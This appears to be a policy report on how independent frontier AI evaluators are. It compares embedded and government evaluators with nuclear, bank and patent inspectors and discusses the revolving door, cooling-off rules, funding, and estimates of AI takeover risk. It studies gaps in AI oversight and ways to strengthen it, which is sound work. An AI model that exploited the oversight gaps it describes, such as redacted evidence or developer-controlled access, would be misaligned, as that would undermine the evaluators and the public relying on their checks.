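The rules on conversations matter because evaluators inside a company often learn about problems informally. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an OpenAI engineer told an evaluator over lunch that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Unless the evaluator found the gap in the records, Apollo could then publish only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.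 The rule does protect the company from careless gossip, because the engineer might be wrong. A fairer version might give OpenAI a deadline to confirm or correct the statement, and let the evaluator publish it, marked as disputed, if OpenAI did neither.

Transluce can likewise request more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This gives Transluce better access to top decision-makers than many banks' risk officers had. But OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part, citing security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are legitimate, but a nuclear plant has no such say over the NRC's inspectors.

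In November, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report on the risk from automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this even though Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed it. This is the clearest sign so far that an evaluator with deep access can still disagree with its host, although one disagreement doesn't show how METR would behave if a release depended on its answer.

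The same work also shows how much a company can keep from the public even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could speed up other developers. That may be true, and the Forum's letter accepts redactions to protect intellectual property. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's interpretation. A second embedded organisation could check it, which is a good argument for the letter's second condition.

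### Who can ask the inspector to leave

Amodei's comparison with bank supervision doesn't hold for authority, because a bank that dislikes an examiner can't end its supervision. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially. Gyges's conclusion that there is "no meaningful check" is too strong, because a published disagreement can embarrass a company or prompt a regulator to ask questions. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to keep looking for findings worth publishing.

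Evaluators who need future access from a developer have a reason to be gentle even if nobody pays them. The Forum's technical standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that it can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. He also argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The leverage problem is harder to fix. An evaluator on a six-week pilot with a possible follow-up is seeking renewal while she writes her report.

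Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work, and no settled standard for what evaluators can see and how they report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. The money could train many more evaluators. However, the Forum's first condition excludes organisations that do other significant business with the developer, and a consulting firm that helps clients deploy AI may struggle to meet that condition.

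| | Detection | Reporting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers acting for the FAA | Deep knowledge of the aircraft | Boeing can affect their pay and ranking | The FAA can refuse certification, if it learns of the problem |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | Free access to the whole plant, though they missed the danger at Davis-Besse | To their own agency, which publishes inspection reports | The NRC can order a shutdown |
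| New York Fed examiners | Wide access, but very large banks | Beim found that many feared speaking up inside the Fed | The Fed can restrict a bank, often in private |
| Embedded AI evaluators | Whatever access the contract allows | In public, after redactions | The developer decides |

### Which safeguards could move to AI

The ban on owning shares is the easiest to copy, and Anthropic already expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A rule should probably also cover spouses, as the NRC's does, and shares in rival developers, since an evaluator who owns those could gain from a harsh report.

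The NRC's right of access would make more difference. Under a similar rule, an evaluator could open any relevant record or attend a meeting without asking first, which matters because she can't request a record she doesn't know exists. The company would have to justify each exception in writing. Secrets about model design would need tighter protection than most plant documents, but the rule could limit what evaluators take away or publish rather than what they see.

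The fault log, an underrated part of nuclear inspection, lets inspectors start with the problems that hundreds of workers have already noticed. AI developers could keep a similar log of failed tests, crashed runs and safety concerns, open to embedded evaluators at any time. Ruth's six crashes would appear there even if she put them in an appendix, and someone with less at stake in the launch could ask about them. Davis-Besse shows that evaluators would also have to know which routine-looking entries matter.

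Seven-year tours don't suit a field this young. A four-month visit may be too short for an evaluator to learn how a developer trains its models, so for now short stays should worry AI companies more than long ones. An organisation such as METR could eventually move individual evaluators between developers every couple of years while keeping a team at each. Beim's findings suggest this would help only if the rest of the team hadn't already become deferential. Strict limits on social contact would have a bigger drawback, because informal conversations are one of the main benefits of sharing an office. Evaluators could have lunch with the engineers, record anything relevant to their conclusions, and leave the final judgment to a colleague who works elsewhere.

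An inspector also needs a standard to check against, as NRC residents have in the terms of a plant's licence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI developers rarely make standard claims that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to test. One such claim at OpenAI is that training did not reward models for undermining human control.

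Apollo Research warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. The power to order a shutdown is the hardest safeguard to copy because only a government can grant it. The FRONTIER Act would grant it for emergencies. Without a law, a developer could still agree to postpone a release for a fixed period whenever an embedded evaluator formally objects, and to have a board committee publish the reasons for any decision to go ahead afterward.

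## Does moving between industry and government weaken scrutiny?

Government evaluators have an advantage over the embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI because their jobs don't depend on the company whose models they test. But some government evaluators used to work for an AI developer, and many could earn more by joining one. The "revolving door" is the movement of people in both directions between an industry and the bodies that oversee it.

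Economists have made opposite predictions about officials who hope to move into better-paid jobs in industry. One is that they go easy on companies that could hire them, which deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call the rent-seeking hypothesis. The other, the human capital hypothesis, is that they are stricter and work harder because companies want to hire people who are good at the job. How officials behave depends on whether employers pay for favours or for skill.

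### Patent examiners

Examiners at the US patent office decide which inventions deserve a patent. Most join straight from university, and after two years they typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000. Law firms that file applications for inventors may pay a former examiner with a law degree a starting salary of up to $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical specialty, so examiners couldn't simply pick easy cases from a favourite firm. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted that firm between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents than they granted other firms. The lower figure accounts for how generous each examiner was and how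 successful each firm usually was. Later patents cited these patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found several patterns that are hard to explain if examiners admired a firm's applications, approved them on their merits and applied for a job there later. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work too. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left the office also granted more patents to firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed showed no such preference.

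An examiner who merely wanted to avoid annoying a possible employer would produce the same figures, even without a secret deal. She would also run little risk of getting caught, because busy supervisors mostly approved junior examiners' decisions without much checking.

### Credit rating analysts

Analysts at credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and some later work for the companies they rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

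*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found evidence for both hypotheses at one agency, Moody's. Kempf followed 245 analysts who rated 24,406 securities between 2000 and 2009, many of them for investment banks that also recruited analysts. She measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later had to correct each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank that did business with Moody's.

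Banks might have hired the most talented analysts, so Kempf also looked at how the same analyst's work changed when a bank job became more likely, for example because banks were recruiting more. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of such a job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. But optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, even though general optimism didn't help her get hired. According to an article in ProMarket, analysts also became less accurate in rating their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's.

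An ambitious analyst could therefore be accurate about most banks and generous to one. Kempf also compared analysts with colleagues at the same agency, so an analyst who did better than her colleagues could still have been far too optimistic. The results don't show whether Moody's as a whole was too generous before the financial crisis.

### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

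SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. When a lawyer's next firm was at the 75th percentile for this kind of work instead of the middle, damages were 28% higher and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to have charged the chief executive. But some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or moved to firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts may have been worth more than courtroom skill in those jobs.

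The study covers only cases the SEC brought, so it can't show whether lawyers dropped some cases to please future employers. But outcomes were no different in cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop. Smallberg, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, accepted the findings but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door affects the SEC, according to the New York Times. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

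The later paper *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) supports the opposite conclusion. Until 2013, the SEC was exempt from a rule that bars well-paid officials from contacting their old agency for a year after they leave. Once the rule applied, SEC lawyers paid enough to fall under it had less to offer a private employer, and their enforcement activity increased. This suggests that the prospect of a private job had led them to enforce less.

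The two studies could both be right. A lawyer who wants a private job might take on fewer cases but fight them harder, because employers notice a big victory but not a case she never opened. An AI evaluator could similarly run a few impressive tests very well and avoid the ones most likely to delay a release, and anyone who checked only the quality of her finished work would think she was excellent.

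The evidence on bank regulators is less direct. In Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi use online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they traded leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi suggest that strict, complicated rules make regulators' knowledge more valuable to banks. Under this "regulatory schooling" theory, the danger is that regulators favour needlessly complex rules.

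*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* offers some support, since companies in its analysis appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after a one-standard-deviation increase in regulation. But neither result shows how a particular regulator treated the bank that later hired her. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi measured enforcement by state and year, so a few favours to future employers might not be visible in the average. They caution against treating the findings as conclusive. Liberty Street Economics is also the blog of the New York Fed, which supervises banks and would presumably welcome this conclusion.

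### When reviewers go easy

Leniency appears most clearly when researchers can match a reviewer's decision to the firm that later hired her. Tabakovic and Wollmann, Cornaggia and colleagues, and Kempf could all do this. Research that averages across a whole agency or state tends to find no leniency, but the averaging may hide it.

It also matters who benefits from the decision. A patent examiner's approval directly helps the law firm she may join. An SEC lawyer usually moves to a firm that defends accused companies, and that firm may value someone who knows how to win cases against such companies. Being tough on a company needn't offend the firm unless the company is its client.

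Reviewers also have more reason to be accurate if future employers can recognize good work. Moody's published its ratings and corrected them later, so a bank could find out which analysts had been right. A patent examiner's work is harder to judge because the quality of a patent takes years to become clear.

In most of these respects, government AI evaluators resemble patent examiners more than SEC lawyers. The company that benefits from a favourable verdict is also a likely next employer, and deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a lot of judgment. But AI companies also want people who can find dangerous abilities that others have missed, and an evaluator can demonstrate that skill in public. The most likely result may be an evaluator who searches eagerly for technical flaws, which engineers admire and can often fix, but interprets an ambiguous result generously when a strict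 reading would delay a launch.

The small number of developers makes this worse. A Moody's analyst could be strict with one bank and still hope to work for a dozen others, but an AI evaluator may have tested all her potential employers within a year or two.

### Reviewers who came from industry

A reviewer's previous job can also affect her work, even if she doesn't plan to return. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee on more than 250 accountants who checked companies' financial statements for the SEC. Many came from large accounting firms, and some reviewed companies that their former firm had audited.

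Teams with one of these connected reviewers flagged errors 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 32% for other teams. If the SEC gave the connected teams simpler filings, that would explain some of the gap. But connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and pushed less often for corrections. Toynbee suspects they did this unconsciously, which would fit the laboratory research on auditors who took their client's side without realising it.

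The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC. A new reviewer had a 3% chance of checking one of her former firm's clients in her first year and a 25% chance in her second, so the agency seemed to avoid such conflicts for only one year.

deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. The two findings may be compatible, because Kubic and Toynbee examined ties to a particular firm, while deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers by whether they had worked in private practice at all. Experience in an industry may do little harm as long as the reviewer isn't judging her former employer or its clients.

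### From AI companies to government

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has deliberately recruited from AI companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice praised this approach in their statement introducing the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The institute used its own headhunters, sent them to California, hired quickly and paid technical staff much more than government usually does. It attracted specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

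The drafters wanted the EU's AI Office to change its recruitment rules because so few people have these skills and want to work in government. They warned that if the office hired in the usual way, many of the best candidates would go to places like the UK institute. The argument is strong, because a regulator that refused to hire from the industry would have trouble finding people who had trained a frontier model, and its staff might not know which questions to ask.

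High pay could also make evaluators more independent, because they would gain less by leaving for a company. But it won't remove their loyalty to former colleagues, and a recent recruit may still own shares in the company she left. The SEC reviewers were checking their old firm's clients, whereas an evaluator from Anthropic who tested one of its models would be judging her former colleagues' work.

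That evaluator might also know where to look. If Ruth, the invented evaluator with the six crashed tests, left her company for a government institute, she could warn the team testing her old company about the crashes without taking part in the team's verdict. The drafters' statement doesn't include how many of the institute's staff came from each developer, so it is hard to tell how often such conflicts arise.

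Some people have also moved from the technology industry into US government policy jobs. Common Dreams reports that Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, now runs the federal personnel office. Moves like this may affect how strictly the government regulates AI, but Kupor's agency doesn't test models.

### From government to AI companies

The best-known count of moves from government to the AI industry includes very few people whose job was clearly to evaluate AI. By August 3, 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified 98 former senior officials who had moved to the industry. The project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, defines the industry broadly to include AI developers, chip makers, lobbying groups, consultants with AI clients, and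 venture capital firms that invest heavily in AI startups.

The number is evidence that AI companies want people who know how government works. It can't show whether officials went easy on those companies before joining them, and most of the officials probably never had the chance to pass or fail a model. The project doesn't compare the number with how many officials joined other industries, and it acknowledges that cuts to the civil service may have pushed some out of government.

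The hires that news reports name are mostly people from politics and policy:

| Person | Government role | AI company role | Tested AI models in government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | Board of OpenAI's foundation | Yes |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser, then director of the same institute | Anthropic staff | Ran the body that did |
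| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council technology coordinator | Anthropic staff | No |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI plan | Head of a new OpenAI policy team | No |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic board | No |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Anthropic adviser | No |

The Daily Beast reported the hiring of Kelly and Chhabra, and Dina's *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026) reported the hiring of Ball. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, counted at least five former Trump officials whom Anthropic and OpenAI had hired that year to work in areas such as strategy and computing capacity.

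Policy hires still matter because a former official can help a company argue for weaker rules, and officials still in government may notice which colleagues got good jobs. But slanted evaluations are a different problem and need different remedies. For example, a limit on lobbying would not address an evaluator who had been generous with a test result six months before she left.

### Paul Christiano

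Christiano has worked for or helped oversee almost every kind of organisation involved in testing frontier models. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that METR later split off from. He was involved with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024, when he stepped down to join the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. There he designed and ran the government's tests of leading companies' models.

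On September 9, 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). He therefore shares in that decision, a power most evaluators lack.

*OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Financial News, reports both hope that the official will strengthen OpenAI's safety work and suspicion that AI companies recruit people like him to influence regulation. It also reports that he remains a senior technical adviser at a Commerce Department safety office and will stay out of its work on OpenAI, including evaluations of the company's models. This recusal addresses the most obvious conflict, but OpenAI also has an interest in how the government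 treats Anthropic and Google, so the recusal should probably also cover work on its direct rivals.

So far Christiano hasn't softened his public views. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and asked people to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify. Two months later, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

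The director's alarming interviews are some evidence against capture, since a director who wanted to please the company would hardly give them. But they don't show how he votes on the committee, which matters more. A company can tolerate such interviews, and may even gain credibility from them, as long as its releases go ahead on time. A better test would be whether the committee delays or blocks a model that OpenAI's executives want to release.

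Christiano is also a poor guide to what an ordinary government evaluator would do, because he was famous long before he joined the government and could probably have worked almost anywhere. A young evaluator with only one good job offer has much more to lose by annoying the company that made it.

### Cooling-off rules

A cooling-off rule limits what people can do for a set time after changing jobs. American law mainly restricts how former officials can try to influence the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that former officials can't represent private clients in matters they handled in office, and that current officials must step aside from certain work while they negotiate a new job.

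Senior officials face a one-year ban on contacting their old agency, but they can advise a new employer behind the scenes. A government evaluator could join an AI company and immediately help it prepare for her old team's next test, as long as she didn't contact the agency. The rule was mainly meant to limit lobbying, and it does little to reduce an evaluator's temptation to be lenient toward a company she might join.

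The one-year rule applies only above a certain base salary, $172,400 in 2021, so officials can also avoid it by earning less. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found suspiciously many salaries just below the limit at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff at those agencies were willing to accept lower pay to avoid the rule. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same pattern among congressional staff, who face a similar rule. A rule for AI evaluators should therefore depend on what they tested, not on their salary.

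Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13%. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because so many officials can stay below the salary limit. The estimates also cover the whole federal government, which has far more candidates to choose from than an AI testing institute does.

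A strict rule would probably do more harm in AI. A researcher who left a developer to spend two years at a government institute, and then had to wait two more years before joining any developer, would be away from frontier research for four years, and much of what she knew could be out of date. Many good candidates would refuse the government job. Bank regulators already have trouble keeping staff. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff tended to leave sooner.

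A ban might also remove a reason to do good work. Kempf warns that stopping analysts from joining any bank could make their ratings less accurate, and suggests that a ban on joining only the banks they had recently rated would do less damage. In AI, though, the narrower ban could be almost as strict as the broad one, because an evaluator may recently have tested every developer's models. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that their findings don't, by themselves, justify restricting where officials work next.

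Rules for new arrivals are less burdensome. A hypothetical government institute has 40 evaluators, eight from each of three developers and 16 from elsewhere. If nobody could judge a former employer's models for three years, the institute would still have at least 32 people to test any company. The rule would be harder to apply in the smallest specialties. If only four of the 40 could run the hardest biology tests and three of them had come from the same company, only one could test that company's model. The other three could still advise her, with their past jobs disclosed, and a partner institute could check the result.

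Kubic and Toynbee's findings suggest that a one-year gap would be too short and that three to five years would be safer. That matters for the FRONTIER Act, which would leave it to regulations to set how recently a verifier's staff could have worked for the company they assess.

To address departures, an institute could require evaluators to immediately report job discussions with a developer and stop working on that developer's models. It could also ask a second team to repeat some of a departing evaluator's recent tests. These measures would target the last year before a move, when Moody's analysts became less accurate about their future employers. Evaluators would still be free to take the job.

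None of these studies covers AI evaluators, and the lists of AI hires contain no test results, so the size of any effect on AI evaluations is unknown. Tabakovic and Wollmann had data on a million patent decisions, whereas a testing institute may assess only a few dozen models a year. But each assessment involves many judgments, such as whether to repeat a failed test or how to score an ambiguous answer. If institutes recorded who made each judgment and where that person worked before and afterward, researchers could compare evaluators' decisions about their past and future employers with their decisions about other companies.

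## Who evaluates frontier AI, and who pays them?

Probably only a few hundred people outside the companies that build frontier models assess them full-time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases this January 2026 estimate on public information about the main non-profits and government institutes. A few hundred more people work on safety inside the companies. A developer, a government or a group of donors may pay an evaluator's salary, and each may have a stake in what she finds.

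### Safety staff inside the companies

The best-known count of safety staff comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In March 2026, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column.

The original column, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), calls this a rough estimate. The total combines about 200 people at OpenAI with two or three at xAI. Safety work has no agreed definition, so it is unclear whether to count a researcher who studies how models represent ideas or an engineer who spends a third of her time on safeguards. Many safety researchers never test a model before release, so the number of evaluators must be smaller.

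The percentage has probably changed since then. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*) and more than 5,000 by late November (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Its safety staff would have had to grow to about two and a half times its size to remain the same share of the company.

Pay at Anthropic and OpenAI is very high. Anthropic's staff cost the company an average of over $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). A few enormous packages can raise this average a lot, so a typical evaluator may receive much less. OpenAI advertised one safety job at $555,000 and hired someone from Anthropic to fill it, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report.

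### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day and closer to $1 trillion by November 28, according to Nolan. Employees who own shares, including those who judge whether a model is safe to release, can now see every day how investors value their work.

Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of her employer's shares, and delaying a major release would lower the share price by 5%. Reporting a failed test would then cost her $100,000. Insider-trading law would generally stop her from selling her shares before the company announced the failure.

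Shares can also give her a reason to be careful. If releasing the model had a 10% chance of causing a scandal that halved the share price, her expected loss from the release would also be $100,000. But the loss from a delay is immediate and almost certain, while the scandal might never happen. The share price would also reflect the harm to the company but not most of the harm to everyone else.

It is unclear how much this affects evaluators in practice, and Moore and colleagues' experiment on agents' pay was too small to settle it.

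The listing does make one remedy easier. Brundage and colleagues point out that people who own shares in a private company often can't sell them at short notice. Once staff are free to trade, a listed company could require its evaluators to sell their shares and pay them an equivalent amount in cash. A company that took the shares away without compensation would probably lose some good candidates to its better-paid research teams.

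A stock market listing can also affect who applies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want shares in a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI before it goes public. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Dario Amodei was worried about people joining for the money rather than the mission. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

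Five people can't represent a workforce of 5,000, and those who left may be unusually critical. Still, the company has more than doubled in size within a year, so most of its staff must be fairly new. It is harder to say whether that makes its evaluators more lenient. Someone who joined for the money may find it easier to admit that a model failed than someone who has staked her career on the belief that Anthropic is the responsible developer.

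### The US government's testing centre

The US government's evaluators work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, where Paul Christiano once ran testing.

The centre has always been small. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, was roughly its fifth employee. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) explained that Congress had never authorised or funded the centre, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what was basically "couch change". Stanford paid Reich's salary, because American law lets outside organisations such as universities and foundations pay for people to become full-time federal employees. This seems fairly harmless when a university pays a philosopher, but it would be more worrying if a foundation invested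 in AI companies paid the person testing their models.

The US centre now receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. At Anthropic's average staff cost, $10 million would pay for about eight people.

The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

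In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, head of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions.

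Less than two weeks later, the White House reportedly fired Cairncross (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*). The intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, took over the cyber office temporarily (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). It isn't clear whether Clayton also took over Cairncross's role at CAISSI.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, and that someone might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That is a serious argument, because a warning achieves little if nobody powerful hears it. But Trump has asked AI companies to police themselves, so his staff might not welcome evidence that self-policing had failed. Political control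 could also make the centre's findings harsher toward a company that had fallen out with the president.

Either kind of interference would be hard to spot while the centre publishes nothing. The informality also makes interference harder to resist, because an evaluator who is unsure whom she works for has no written rule to cite when someone asks her to soften a conclusion.

Government evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Reich said that developers voluntarily gave the institute early access to their models, and that this suited them because they could say they weren't evaluating themselves. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Reich worried that the public would treat the institute's tests as a safety certificate, although they covered only a narrow range of risks. A company could benefit from that misunderstanding without influencing the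 tests.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also report that it publishes more about its methods and findings than most government bodies do. Its funding doesn't depend on the developers it tests, but it needs their cooperation. A government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain also may not want to embarrass them.

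The most useful staffing figure for the EU's AI Office is only a target, the 100 people the European code's drafters wanted in its AI safety unit. The office pays METR for technical advice on the risk of losing control of AI. METR says that this contract provides a small part of its income and that the UK institute is among its donors.

These links make sense when so few people have the skills, but they make the checks less independent than they look. If METR had a blind spot about how models might escape control, both its work at Anthropic and its advice to the AI Office could reflect it, and agreement between the two would be weaker evidence.

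### Non-profit evaluators

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Brundage and colleagues estimate that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 in January. Some groups specialise in one kind of danger, such as SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the much larger research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. It had 12 members by November 2026.

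These groups are tiny compared with the companies they assess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, so it could investigate one question in some depth, but it couldn't have monitored the whole company.

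Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most of the organisations that assess AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people at the trading firm Jane Street. Having many donors should make it easier for METR to survive losing one, though its donor list doesn't show how much each gives.

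METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. Gyges argues that these are worth many millions of dollars and amount to payment in kind. This argument has some merit, because METR's research would become more expensive if a developer stopped supplying them. But tokens for testing a model don't make METR's staff richer, so they are less of a temptation than a fee would be.

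| Workplace | Size | Who pays | Main pressure on evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large developers | About 373 safety staff in March 2026 | The developer, often partly in shares | A delay can cost them and their colleagues money |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | US government | The White House can change their leaders and priorities, and developers can refuse access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | UK government | Ministers may want investment, and developers can refuse access |
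| METR | 35 staff in August 2026 | Donors, including the UK institute, and a small EU contract | Developers supply access and free tokens |

### The case against the outsiders

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have financial ties to the industry. Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the same few billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the organisations evaluating those companies. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and gives high priority to the dangers of advanced AI.

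Bak-Coleman mapped these connections for the Forum's members. One member, Guidelight, sets safety standards for AI companies. Its chief executive previously advised OpenAI, managed an AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and worked at two research organisations that effective altruist donors supported. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity linked to investors in BP and Shell funded the inspectors of those companies' oil rigs.

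Under METR's policy, the test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks the whole field fails this test. He criticizes the field's structure and how it looks to the public, but doesn't accuse particular evaluators of dishonesty.

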